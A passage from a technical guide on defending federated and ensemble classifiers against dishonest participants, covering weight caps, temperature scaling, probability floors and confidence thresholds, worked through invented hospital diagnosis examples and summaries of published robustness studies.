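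An algorithm in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2023) reaches the same result by sorting the largest weights and finding in one pass how many belong at the cap. *Projection onto the capped simplex* (Wang and Lu, 2015) instead finds the permitted weights closest to the original ones in Euclidean distance. Here that means adding the same amount to every uncapped weight rather than multiplying each by the same factor, so the last three weights would be 0.187, 0.167 and 0.147.

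The difference is small in this example, but it matters if the server has given a participant a weight of zero for misconduct. Multiplication leaves that weight at zero, while addition gives the participant some influence again unless the server removes it from the list first. However, multiplication fails when all the uncapped weights are zero, and the server then has to share the excess equally among the participants it still accepts.

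Capping should be the last step before averaging, because any later rescaling can raise a weight above the cap again. This can happen when the server rejects some submissions for low confidence and divides their weight among the rest.

### Choosing the cap

The answer to a query depends on the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Suppose the honest participants' weighted mean gives the correct class a lead of *L*. A dishonest participant does the most harm by putting all its probability on the runner-up, which leaves a lead of (1 − *w*)*L* − *w*. This is positive when *L* is greater than *w*/(1 − *w*), so an answer is safe from one participant if the honest lead exceeds *c*/(1 − *c*):

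| Cap | Honest lead needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.111 |
| 0.20 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 0.40 | 0.667 |
| 0.50 | 1.000 |

The patient in the example has an honest lead of 0.285, which is enough to protect the correct answer under a cap of 0.20 but not under a cap of 0.25. With a cap of 0.50, one participant could block any correct answer unless the others were certain of it.

A low cap has a price. At 1/*n*, all the weights are equal and a better model earns no extra influence. As Allouah and colleagues found, equal weighting can be disastrous when participants' data differ greatly. Consider a second patient, who has a rare form of the disease. One honest hospital specialises in it and submits 0.95, while the other four, also honest, submit 0.38. The combined probability is 0.38 + 0.57*w*, where *w* is now the specialist's weight:

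- With no cap and a weight of 0.40, it is 0.608.
- With a cap of 0.25, it is 0.523.
- With a cap of 0.20, it is 0.494, and the ensemble misses the disease.

The specialist needs a weight above 0.211, and the first patient needs a cap below 0.222. A cap of 0.22 gives both patients the right diagnosis, but only because there are just two. With hundreds of patients, some will need a higher cap and others a lower one.

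An operator with labelled examples can measure this conflict. For each possible cap, it calculates the ensemble's accuracy when everyone submits real predictions. It then replaces one participant's submissions at a time with predictions that put all the probability on the class the other participants rank second, and counts how many correct answers become wrong. The highest count for any participant is the damage to weigh against the accuracy gained from a higher cap. The examples have to include enough rare cases that need the specialist, or the calculation will wrongly favour equal weights.

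Larger ensembles can give better models more weight while still limiting each participant's influence. With 100 participants, a cap of 0.03 allows the best model three times the average weight, yet a dishonest participant can change an answer only if the honest lead is 0.031 or less. With five participants, even a cap of 0.25 is too high to protect the first patient's answer. Weight caps are therefore most useful when there are dozens of participants. In a very small ensemble, the operator mostly has to choose between weighting participants equally and trusting those given more weight.

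A cap also helps against honest errors. Kovalchuk and colleagues' error bound contains *S*, the sum of the squared weights, and averaging cancels more independent noise when *S* is lower. If no weight exceeds *c*, *S* cannot exceed *c*, because each squared weight is at most *c* times the weight.

The operator also has to plan for missing participants. If one of the five hospitals is offline, a cap of 0.20 can't be met, because four weights of 0.20 add up to only 0.80. The server has to raise the cap to at least 0.25 or withhold the answer. Raising the cap is risky for the first patient, because if any honest hospital is missing, the dishonest one's weight rises to 0.25 and the combined probability falls to between 0.470 and 0.495, depending on which hospital is missing. An attacker that can't change its own weight directly may still be able to raise it by taking an honest hospital offline.

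### False reports can win weight only up to the cap

The dishonest hospital can get a weight of 0.40 just by overstating its accuracy. Suppose the server weights hospitals by how far their reported accuracy exceeds 50%, the score for guessing. Four hospitals truthfully report 68.75%, and the fifth claims 100%. The honest hospitals each exceed 50% by 18.75 points and the fifth by 50, which gives the weights in the example, 0.15 and 0.40. A much more believable claim of 75% would give the fifth hospital a weight of 0.25, still enough to change the first patient's diagnosis.

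With a cap of 0.22, both claims earn the same weight, 0.22. An honest report of 68.75% would have earned 0.20, so lying adds only 0.02 to the hospital's weight. This limit holds even if the server doesn't know who is lying. The server must still assume that a dishonest participant will reach the cap, especially if the server publishes the weighting rule.

Dataset sizes are just as easy to falsify. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) calls this the weight attack and describes two versions:

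- An attacker with an ordinary amount of data claims to have far more. If four hospitals have 15,000 records each and the fifth claims a million, the fifth gets 94% of the weight. A cap stops this.
- An attacker with very little data claims an ordinary amount. A hospital with 500 records should get less than 1% of the weight, but it gets 20% if it claims 15,000. A cap of 0.22 has no effect on this.

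The second version shows why a cap cannot replace checking quality, because a cap limits a participant's weight without assessing whether the participant deserves it.

False reports can also build up over time. In Rahman, Hasan and colleagues' *AntiFLipper* (2025), each participant tests the server's shared model on its own data and reports the accuracy. The server squares the difference between each report and the average, then adds one tenth of the result to the participant's trust score if the report was above average, or subtracts it if the report was below. It then rescales the scores to sum to 1 and uses them as weights. A participant that flips its labels should report low accuracy, because the shared model disagrees with its false labels.

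Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can escape the penalty by reporting a made-up number close to the average, and that their method cannot detect this. They assume that protected software prevents participants from changing their reports.

Without that protection, a participant that inflates its reports gains weight as well as avoiding a penalty. Suppose 19 of 20 participants always report 70% and the last always reports 100%. Under the published formula, that participant's weight grows from 5% to about 59% in 100 rounds, the length of the CIFAR-10 tests. The method sets no upper limit on trust before rescaling. A cap of 0.10 would stop the growth after seven rounds.

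### Lowering the weight of biased models

Some weighting schemes try to give a dishonest participant less than an equal share of influence. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) does this for lenders that jointly train a model. The attacker keeps its own model accurate but makes it treat two groups of people as differently as possible, so weighting by accuracy would not reduce the attacker's influence.

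Each participant reports a score *F* between 0 and 1. It measures how much the model's success at identifying true positive cases differs between the two groups, with 0 meaning no difference. The server then gives participant *i* the weight

*w*ᵢ = (η − *F*ᵢ)/(the sum of η − *F* over all participants)

where η is a number slightly above 1. A greater difference always means less weight, but nobody's weight reaches zero. Trivedi and colleagues prove both properties and confirmed the algebra with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

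Trivedi and colleagues don't set a fixed cap on each participant's weight. Suppose η is 1.01 and four honest hospitals each score 0.30. A fifth hospital with a score of 0.85 gets a weight of 0.053 if it reports honestly, but 0.262 if it claims a score of 0. The proofs assume honest scores, which Trivedi and colleagues call the sharpest limitation of their work. A separate cap would limit how much weight a participant can gain by reporting a false score.

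The test used three participants, one of them dishonest, so an equal share of the weight was 0.333. On Taiwan Credit, a set of credit-card records, the scheme reduced the attacker's weight to 0.198 when the attack lowered its model's accuracy by about half a percentage point. A stronger attack lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and left the attacker with a weight of 0.152. On Adult, a set of income records, the attacker received slightly more than an equal share, between 0.335 and 0.343, at three of the four attack strengths. The honest models there were so uneven that the attacker looked fairer than average, and the method can only penalise a participant that stands out from the others. These figures are averages over three random seeds.

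The participants in these tests shared parameters, so the percentages don't apply to an ensemble that shares predictions. The weighting formula still applies, since it uses only the scores. A server that receives predictions can calculate the scores itself if it has labelled examples and knows which group each person belongs to. It would then have much less need for honest reports from participants, provided they can't recognise the test examples.

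An attacker's influence is easier to bound when participants share predictions instead of parameters. In *Fairis*, Trivedi and colleagues prove that an attacker who sends parameter updates can move the shared model by at most its weight times *C*, the maximum length of an update. This bound requires clipping, which shortened between 9% and 31% of honest updates in their tests. A probability vector is never longer than 1, so a server that accepts only valid probabilities gets the same kind of bound without altering any honest submission.

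### Learning the weights under a cap

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, build a cap into a method called FedLAW, which adjusts the weights during training. Participants send gradients and report the shared model's loss on their own data. In each round, the server:

1. combines the gradients using the current weights and sends out a trial version of the model;
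2. collects new gradients and losses for that version;
3. raises the weights of participants whose gradients agree with the group's and whose losses are low;
4. sets all but the *s* largest weights to zero;
5. applies the cap to the rest, using Wang and Lu's method.

The weights of *s* participants, each capped at *c*, can add up to 1 only if *sc* is at least 1. To exclude *f* dishonest participants out of *n*, Parsa and colleagues set *s* to *n* − *f* and *c* to 1/(*n* − *f*), which forces every remaining participant to have the same weight. The proof of their main robustness theorem uses these values, so the theorem supports choosing whom to exclude but not the flexible weighting of honest participants, which they present as an advantage of the method. The theorem also requires *n* to be at least 2*f* + 2 and limits the length of dishonest gradients.

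With five hospitals, one of them dishonest, the cap would be 0.25. If the server excluded the dishonest hospital, the combined probability for the first patient would be the mean of the honest hospitals' probabilities, 0.6425. If it excluded an honest hospital by mistake, the dishonest hospital's weight would rise from 0.20 to 0.25 and the diagnosis would be wrong, just as when an honest hospital is offline. Excluding the wrong participants can therefore be worse than weighting all participants equally.

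Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW against several established defences, using 200 participants with non-IID data and making up to 40% of them dishonest. FedLAW usually picked the honest participants. On CIFAR-10, with 40% of participants flipping labels, it reached 70.5% accuracy. The next best was Bulyan, an older method that filters out unusual updates, at 62.2%. FedLAW's lead was smaller when the dishonest participants sent reversed gradients and the data were more uneven, at 59.4% against 56.2%. When attackers kept their false gradients close to the honest average, FedLAW did about as well as the best alternatives.

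Participants report their own losses, so a dishonest one can claim a low loss to gain weight. When Parsa and colleagues tested this, the attackers' weights still fell to nearly zero, but later. The server could still detect that the attackers' gradients were inconsistent with those of the other participants.

A server that receives only predictions has no gradients to compare, so that result and the accuracy figures do not apply to it. The rule for compatible values of *s* and *c* and the method of applying the cap still apply, because they concern only the weights. If such a server relied only on reported losses, a participant could reach the cap and stay there by reporting a false but convincing loss. Several colluding participants could each reach the cap this way.

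## Softening probabilities with a temperature

Temperature scaling moves the probabilities in a submission closer together or further apart, whereas a weight cap only limits how much the submission counts. For the five hospitals, softening every submission before averaging turns a correct diagnosis into a wrong one, even though an operator might expect it to weaken the extreme probabilities that dishonest participants often send.

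### The formula for logits and for probabilities

Suppose a submission has logits *z*₁ to *z*_K, one for each of *K* classes. At temperature *T*, softmax gives class *k* the probability

*p*ₖ(*T*) = e^(*z*ₖ/*T*) / (e^(*z*₁/*T*) + … + e^(*z*_K/*T*))

Ordinary softmax is the case *T* = 1. A server that receives probabilities can do the same without knowing the logits. Each probability is e^(*z*ₖ) divided by a total that is the same for every class, and this total cancels when the server raises the probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescales them:

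*p*ₖ(*T*) = *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) / (*p*₁^(1/*T*) + … + *p*_K^(1/*T*))

At *T* = 2, the server takes the square root of each probability and divides each root by the sum of the roots. A hospital's probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 have square roots of 0.837 and 0.548, which rescale to 0.604 and 0.396.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the two formulas always agree. It also proves that raising the temperature of a classifier's prediction increases its entropy and never changes the order of the classes. As *T* falls towards 0, all the probability moves to the top class. As *T* grows, the prediction approaches an even split between the classes that started with nonzero probability. These results apply to single predictions, and the order of the classes can change when a server softens several predictions and then averages them.

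### What temperature is normally for

A temperature is commonly used to calibrate a model, which means making its confidence match how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that large modern networks are often overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while that of a 110-layer network was much higher than its accuracy. A single temperature, chosen on labelled examples that the model had not trained on, was often the most effective remedy.

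They measured the problem with the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.90 confidence and gets 48 right, and makes 40 at 0.60 and gets 24 right. The differences are 0.10 and 0, so the error is 0.06.

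The other common use is distillation, where a high temperature gives the student more information about the less likely classes. Itahara, Nishio and colleagues (2020), in *Distillation-Based Semi-Supervised Federated Learning*, give the example of a handwritten 7 to which a model assigns a probability of 0.10 for "1" and 0.01 for "4", because a 7 looks more like a 1. If the remaining 0.89 is on "7", a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities for "7", "1" and "4" to 0.69, 0.23 and 0.07, which makes the resemblance easier to learn. They note that the original form of distillation used a temperature of 20.

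In both uses, the temperature adjusts the output of one trusted model. Neither was meant to settle a disagreement between honest and dishonest participants.

### Softening all five hospitals

With equal weights and no softening, the first patient's combined probability was 0.516, just enough for a correct diagnosis. At *T* = 2, the honest predictions of 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.62 become 0.604, 0.577, 0.551 and 0.561, and the dishonest 0.01 becomes 0.091. The average falls to 0.477, so the ensemble misses the disease.

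The false prediction did become less extreme. Its distance from 0.5, the uniform prediction for two classes, shrank from 0.490 to 0.409. But the average honest distance shrank from 0.143 to 0.073, which is a much larger reduction in proportion. Four honest hospitals can outweigh the fifth only if its distance is less than four times their average, so the ratio between the two decides the answer:

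| Temperature | Average honest distance from 0.5 | Dishonest distance | Ratio | Combined probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.800 | correct |
| 0.5 | 0.260 | 0.500 | 1.9 | 0.608 | correct |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.490 | 3.4 | 0.516 | correct |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.409 | 5.6 | 0.477 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.259 | 7.0 | 0.478 | wrong |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.113 | 7.7 | 0.489 | wrong |

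These are calculations for an invented patient, not experimental results. The answer becomes wrong at a temperature of only about 1.2.

### Why the most extreme prediction gains influence

When *x* is small, e^*x* is approximately 1 + *x*. At a high temperature every *z*/*T* is small, so participant *i*'s softened probability for class *k* is approximately

1/*K* + (*z*ᵢₖ − *m*ᵢ)/(*KT*)

where *m*ᵢ is the mean of that participant's logits. Taking the weighted average over all participants gives

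Pₖ ≈ 1/*K* + (the weighted average of *z*ᵢₖ − the weighted average of *m*ᵢ)/(*KT*)

Only the weighted average of *z*ᵢₖ differs from class to class. At high temperatures, the ensemble therefore ranks the classes almost exactly as averaging raw logits would, and extreme values have the most influence on that average. With two classes, the formula becomes 0.5 plus the average logit gap divided by 4*T*. The hospitals' average gap is −0.45, which gives 0.489 at *T* = 10, as in the table.

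A valid submission still can't move a softened average by more than its weight. But softening shrinks the honest hospitals' lead, so this limit protects fewer answers.

At the other extreme, a temperature near 0 turns each submission into a vote for its top class. This works for the first patient, with a majority of four to one. For the second patient from the section on weight caps, it gives the wrong answer, because only the specialist recognised the rare disease, at 0.95, and is outvoted by the other four hospitals, which submitted 0.38.

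For that second patient, softening at *T* = 2 changes the specialist's prediction to 0.813 and the others to 0.439. This raises the equally weighted average from 0.494 to 0.514, which corrects the diagnosis. A shared temperature above 1 gives more relative influence to the most certain hospital, whether that hospital is a specialist or is submitting false predictions.

### Two ways to escape softening

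If a participant puts all its probability on one class, temperature has no effect on its submission, because raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged. Both of Roux and colleagues' attacks use such submissions. If the fifth hospital submits 0 instead of 0.01, the combined probability is 0.514 without softening and 0.459 at *T* = 2. Refusing exact zeros would not help much, because a probability of 10⁻¹² only rises to 10⁻⁶ at *T* = 2.

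A participant that sends logits can multiply them by *T* in advance, which cancels the server's division. The fifth hospital would double its gap from −4.60 to −9.19, and the server would halve it again. Its prediction would still count as 0.01 while the honest ones moved towards 0.5, and the combined probability would be 0.461. The attacker doesn't need to know *T* exactly, since a larger factor does more harm. Yu and colleagues build such a multiplication into their attack. A participant that sends probabilities can get the same effect by sharpening them, for example by submitting 0.0001 so that it counts as about 0.01.

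### Limiting submissions before softening them

The server can close both routes by limiting extreme values first. With two classes, it can set a floor and treat any lower probability as equal to the floor, which also limits the other class's probability from above. For the first patient, the combined probability is then:

| Floor | Without softening | At *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.477 |
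| 0.05 | 0.524 | 0.496 |
| 0.10 | 0.534 | 0.509 |

A floor of 0.05 is too low to protect the diagnosis at *T* = 2, but 0.10 is enough. The fifth hospital can't avoid the floor by submitting 0. The diagnosis was safest with the floor and no softening, so softening needs another justification, such as making overconfident honest models more reliable.

The floor also affects honest specialists. Under a weight cap of 0.22, the second patient's combined probability was 0.505. Adding a floor of 0.10 reduces the specialist's 0.95 to 0.90 and the combined probability to 0.494, so the ensemble misses the disease again.

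With more than two classes, rescaling can undo a simple floor, just as it can undo a badly applied weight cap. If the server raises the zeros in (1, 0, 0) to 0.10, the total becomes 1.2, and rescaling lowers them to 0.083. It is easier to limit the gap between logits. The server finds the largest logit and raises any other that is more than *B* below it to exactly *B* below it. For submitted probabilities, this means none may be less than e^(−*B*) times the largest, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

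The highest confidence a submission can then have is

1/(1 + (*K* − 1)e^(−*B*))

With *B* = 2.2, the highest confidence allowed is 0.90 for two classes but only 0.50 for ten. Ten classes need a *B* of about 4.4 to allow a confidence of 0.90. The limit has to come before the division by *T*, because applying the same *B* afterwards at *T* = 2 would allow an original gap twice as large.

Mixing every submission with the uniform prediction is a weaker alternative. If the server keeps 80% of each submission and spreads the other 20% evenly over two classes, no probability can be below 0.10. But this shrinks every hospital's distance from 0.5 by the same proportion, so mixing alone can never change which class has the higher average probability. The first patient's result, for example, moves from 0.516 to 0.513.

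### A separate temperature for each participant

A server with labelled examples can correct each participant's predictions separately. At *T* = 4, the dishonest hospital's prediction of 0.01 becomes 0.241. If the server leaves the honest predictions unchanged, the combined probability rises from 0.516 to 0.562. Applying the same temperature to every participant gave 0.478.

To choose a participant's temperature, the server collects the participant's predictions for the labelled examples and finds the *T* that minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(the probability given to the correct class). Mattei and Loureiro show that this loss is convex in 1/*T*, which makes the search easy because any local minimum is also the global minimum.

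With two classes there is a simple case that can be solved by hand. If a hospital always has confidence *c* and is right a fraction *a* of the time, the best temperature is

*T* = ln(*c*/(1 − *c*)) / ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))

as long as *a* is above 0.5. A hospital that is always 99% confident but right only 76% of the time gets a temperature of about 4, the value in the example. If it is right half the time or less, the best temperature is infinite, and every prediction that isn't completely certain becomes 0.5.

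Fitting on a small labelled set can give a misleading temperature. If a participant gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as *T* approaches 0, so the fitted temperature makes that participant's predictions as confident as possible. A dishonest participant could try to cause this by recognising the server's test examples and answering them correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest a constraint that amounts to requiring *T* to be at least 1, so that fitting can't make a participant more confident. The constraint also prevents the server from correcting an underconfident participant.

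The server also needs the limit on extreme values when it fits the temperature. A single wrong prediction with all its probability on one class makes the cross-entropy infinite at every temperature, so the server cannot choose a temperature by minimising it.

A fitted temperature also averages over all the examples. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains that using a single parameter helps prevent overfitting on small datasets with many classes, but can be the wrong correction when a model's errors follow another pattern, as they do with selective lying. Suppose the fifth hospital is always 99% confident and is right about 97% of patients, because it lies about only a few. Its fitted temperature is 1.32, which raises a probability of 0.01 to just 0.03, and the first patient's result rises only from 0.516 to 0.520. A separate temperature for each participant therefore works against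 those that are often wrong, but does little against one that lies only about chosen patients.

Honest participants can also receive the wrong temperature. Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will later be used on. But a specialist hospital may do badly on a test set of common diseases and receive a high temperature, which reduces its influence on the rare cases where its predictions would help the ensemble.

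### Sharpening the combined prediction

Itahara and colleagues use temperature to sharpen probabilities instead of softening them, and they apply it at a different point. In their method, DS-FL, the server first averages the participants' probabilities, then applies a softmax with *T* = 0.1 to the average. They did this to speed up training on non-IID data. When participants have seen different classes, the average of their probabilities can be almost uniform, and a student learns little from it.

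The experiments used 100 participants, most of which had images from only a couple of classes. On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing pictures, sharpening raised the highest accuracy reached during training by 4.0 to 13.7 percentage points over plain averaging, depending on the size of the public dataset. On the easier MNIST digits, it lowered the highest accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points but still made training faster.

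Changing the temperature of the combined prediction can't change the answer, unlike softening each submission, because it keeps the classes in the same order. DS-FL's rule would raise the first patient's 0.516 to 0.58. Softening the average at *T* = 2 would lower it to 0.508, and the diagnosis would still be correct. An operator who only wants less confident output should therefore average first and soften afterwards.

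DS-FL applies its temperature in a softmax that takes probabilities as input, which differs from the definition above. Azuma, Nishio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft-Label Caching and Sharpening for Communication-Efficient Federated Distillation* that some earlier papers call softmax outputs "logits", and the DS-FL paper does too. The distinction matters when setting *T* because probabilities differ by at most 1, so a softmax over them is fairly even unless *T* is very small. At *T* = 0.5, it softens 0.90 to 0.83, and at *T* = 0.1, it sharpens 0.90 to 0.9997. The softening at *T* = 0.5 is consistent with the results of Itahara and colleagues at that temperature, where predictions had higher entropy than under plain averaging and training was slower.

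Azuma and colleagues argue that no single temperature in DS-FL suits both clear and ambiguous predictions, because a value low enough to sharpen an ambiguous prediction removes nearly all the information about the less likely classes from a clear one. They instead raise the averaged probabilities to a power β and rescale them, which is the earlier formula with β = 1/*T*. Setting β = 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. *Rethinking Semi-Supervised Federated Learning* (2023) applies the same formula to a teacher model's predictions for unlabelled images.

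After tuning both methods on CIFAR-10, Azuma and colleagues gained about 3 points of accuracy over DS-FL's rule with very uneven data and about 4 points with moderately uneven data. But in the moderate case the best β was 1.0, which is a plain average with no sharpening. They chose the settings by test accuracy, so the exact gains are less certain.

Itahara and colleagues claim that sharpening also protects against attacks. In one test, every participant mislabelled some of its classes, and accuracy held up better with sharpening than with plain averaging. But each participant chose its false labels independently, so the errors were scattered and the correct class could still have the highest average probability. Sharpening can strengthen coordinated errors. In the earlier scan example, two of the five hospitals put all their probability on bacterial pneumonia, which raised the average for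 that false diagnosis to 0.52. DS-FL's rule would raise it further to 0.87, and a student would learn the false diagnosis with that higher confidence.

In another test, one malicious participant among 100 sent predictions from a model it had trained to sort clothing as well as digits, hoping the server's model would learn both. The attack worked against federated averaging, where the server's model classified 90.4% of the clothing as the attacker wanted. It failed in DS-FL, where the rate was 8.7% when the server sharpened the average and 9.6% when it did not, about what guessing would give. The protection can't have come from sharpening, since plain averaging did almost as well. The attack was designed for systems that share parameters, so it is a weak test of prediction sharing.

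### An attack that uses temperature

A dishonest participant can use temperature to damage a model's confidence while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. *Temperature Scaling Attack Disrupting Model Confidence in Federated Learning* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces such an attack for participants that share parameter updates. The attackers train on correctly labelled data but divide the logits by a temperature τ during training. Everyone later uses the shared model at the ordinary temperature of 1.

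A high training temperature makes the final model overconfident, and a low one makes it underconfident. With τ = 5, a logit gap of 5 is reduced to 1 during training, which gives a confidence of only 0.73. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart, even though the same gap already gives a confidence of 0.993 in ordinary use.

Dividing the logits by τ also shrinks the gradient by roughly the same factor. The attackers compensate by multiplying their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by τ. Their updates then look much like honest ones. In a test on CIFAR-10, their cosine similarity to honest updates, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed at about 0.93 or higher. The similarity was typically 0.2 or less for label-flipping attacks.

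Lee and colleagues used 50 participants, 13 of them dishonest, with moderately non-IID data and five random seeds. The server drew five participants in each of 100 rounds. In the table, calibration errors are in percentage points, and a positive number in the last column means overconfidence.

| Dataset | Attackers' τ | Accuracy | Calibration error | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
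| MNIST | 1 (no attack) | 91.6% | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| MNIST | 5 | 91.1% | 5.0 | +5.0 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 91.4% | 5.3 | −5.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 (no attack) | 68.6% | 1.6 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 67.6% | 13.5 | +13.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2 | 68.3% | 7.7 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 (no attack) | 36.2% | 15.6 | +15.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 37.6% | 38.2 | +38.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 35.4% | 11.6 | +2.9 |

An operator who watched only accuracy would not notice the attack. But the attack doesn't always make calibration worse. The CIFAR-100 model was already overconfident, so pushing it towards underconfidence lowered its calibration error, though results at that setting varied widely between seeds. A τ of 2 also lowered calibration error on MNIST, from 3.1 to 0.9. An attacker therefore has to know whether the model is already overconfident or underconfident to be sure of making its calibration worse.

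Existing defences did not stop the attack reliably. FoolsGold and MultiKrum, which compare participants' updates with one another, reduced accuracy to below about 50% and still left confidence distorted. FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes on trusted data, preserved accuracy better but only partly reduced the overconfidence. Lee and colleagues also tried to repair the finished model with 10 to 500 labelled examples. Ordinary temperature scaling worked best of the four repairs but did not consistently restore normal calibration.

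Confidence matters most when it determines which predictions are checked. In another test with heart recordings, the system sent any prediction with a confidence below 0.9 to a clinician. Attackers using τ = 5 increased the number of wrong predictions that escaped this check from 250 to 1,812. Attackers using τ = 0.2 increased the number of correct predictions sent to a clinician from 1,647 to 8,465.

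In an ensemble that shares predictions, the attack needs no special training, because a participant can sharpen or soften its own submission. Suppose the fifth hospital's model gives the first patient a probability of 0.65. If the hospital submits this honestly, the combined probability is 0.644. Without changing its own answer, the hospital can raise the combined probability to 0.714 by submitting 1, or lower it to just above 0.614 by submitting slightly more than 0.5. The weight cap limits both shifts. A separate temperature should correct exaggerated confidence if the hospital also exaggerates on the server's labelled examples and the server first limits extreme values. But if *T* must be at least 1, the temperature can't correct understated confidence.

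## Setting confidence thresholds

In the heart-recording test, the attackers did their damage by changing the confidence scores that decided which predictions a clinician would check. Any system with a confidence threshold has this weakness to some degree, but the name covers three different rules:

- A submission minimum drops any submission with too little confidence. Its purpose is to keep models that are guessing from diluting the predictions of models that know the case.
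- A submission maximum rejects or limits any submission with suspiciously high confidence. It should stop one participant from dominating the average with an extreme value.
- A combined minimum applies to the ensemble's result. If that isn't confident enough, the server gives no answer or passes the case to a person.

The hospital examples in this section use equal weights. With two classes, the dishonest hospital's submission of 0.01 for the disease has a confidence of 0.99, the highest of the five.

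### Dropping unsure submissions

A submission minimum of 0.65 drops the honest hospitals at 0.60 and 0.62 but keeps the dishonest one. The remaining submissions average 0.453, so the ensemble misses the disease. Other minimums do no better:

| Submission minimum | Submissions that remain | Combined probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | all five | 0.516 | correct |
| 0.61 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.62, 0.01 | 0.495 | wrong |
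| 0.65 | 0.70, 0.65, 0.01 | 0.453 | wrong |
| 0.70 | 0.70, 0.01 | 0.355 | wrong |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.010 | wrong |

Each honest hospital that drops out also increases the dishonest one's weight, from 0.20 with all five to 0.33 with three.

The uncertain predictions that this rule removes do little harm to a single answer. A hospital that submits 0.50 pulls the average towards 0.50 but can't move it to the other side. This pull matters more in distillation, where DS-FL sharpens the average to counter it.

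### Rejecting or limiting very sure submissions

Rejecting every submission with a confidence above 0.95 works much better for the first patient. The server discards the dishonest hospital's 0.01, and the other four submissions average 0.643. If the dishonest hospital knows the limit, it can submit a less extreme false value, such as 0.06, which the server accepts. The combined probability is then 0.526, and the diagnosis is still correct.

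However, rejection can cause serious errors in easy cases. Suppose a third patient obviously has the disease, and the honest hospitals submit 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. All four exceed the limit, so the server rejects them. If the dishonest hospital submits 0.06, the server keeps only that submission and reports that the patient is healthy. Modern networks are often overconfident, so honest submissions could exceed such a limit regularly.

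It is safer to cap confidence at 0.95 and keep the submission, as the floor of 0.05 in the previous section did. The result is then 0.524 for the first patient and 0.772 for the third.

### Withholding close results

If the server requires a combined confidence of at least 0.55, it withholds the first patient's diagnosis, which was correct but had very little support at 0.516. For the second patient, whose rare disease only the specialist recognised, the combined probability of disease was 0.494. The ensemble would have wrongly reported no disease with a confidence of 0.506, so withholding that result prevents an error.

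A combined minimum also lets a dishonest participant block answers. The first patient's honest mean is 0.6425, so the fifth hospital can block the diagnosis by submitting any value below 0.18. For a patient with an honest mean of 0.60, any value below 0.35 is enough, which looks like ordinary disagreement.

A higher minimum makes false answers harder to produce and correct ones easier to block. The table shows what one of five equally weighted hospitals can do to a patient who has the disease:

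| Combined minimum | It can cause a wrong answer if the honest mean is below | It can block the correct answer if the honest mean is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | never |
| 0.55 | 0.563 | 0.688 |
| 0.60 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.875 |

At a threshold of 0.60, the dishonest hospital can no longer overrule the others, because the server gives a wrong answer only if the honest hospitals' mean is also on the wrong side of 0.5. The same reasoning works for any number of classes. A participant with weight *w* can add at most *w* to the top class's lead over any other class. If the combined lead exceeds *w*, the rest must come from the honest participants, so their mean favours the same class. Under a weight cap *c*, no single participant can therefore decide the answer if the server answers only when the lead exceeds *c*, although the honest participants may still all be wrong.

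With more than two classes, the lead is also a better check than the confidence. A result of 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05 has higher confidence than one of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, but a single participant with very little weight could reverse the first result.

Consensus protocols, which let computers in a network agree on a shared record, involve a similar choice. According to *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023), a voting threshold that is too low allows conflicting decisions, and one that is too high can prevent any decision. The usual threshold is two thirds of the votes, rounded up, which works as long as fewer than a third of the computers are Byzantine (faulty or dishonest). Five hospitals would need four votes and could tolerate one dishonest hospital.

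An operator can look for blocking by recalculating each withheld result without each participant in turn. For the first patient, removing the fifth hospital raises the confidence to 0.643, well above the minimum, while removing any other hospital leaves it below 0.55. A participant whose removal repeatedly releases a result deserves a closer look, but the server shouldn't exclude it automatically. For the second patient, the specialist is the only hospital whose removal would release an answer, and that answer would be wrong.

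### Confidence in classes a model never saw

A minimum confidence for submitting predictions can fail even when every participant is honest. A model's probabilities must sum to 1 even when an input is unlike its training data, and a model that was never trained on a class will usually give most of the probability to the classes it was trained on.

Suppose a patient has bacterial pneumonia. Four hospitals know the disease but find the scan difficult, and each submits 0.60 for bacterial pneumonia, 0.30 for viral pneumonia and 0.10 for clear lungs. A fifth hospital has never treated a bacterial case and submits 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08. The plain average correctly favours bacterial pneumonia, by 0.484 to 0.420. A submission minimum of 0.65 removes the four correct predictions, so the ensemble wrongly chooses viral pneumonia.

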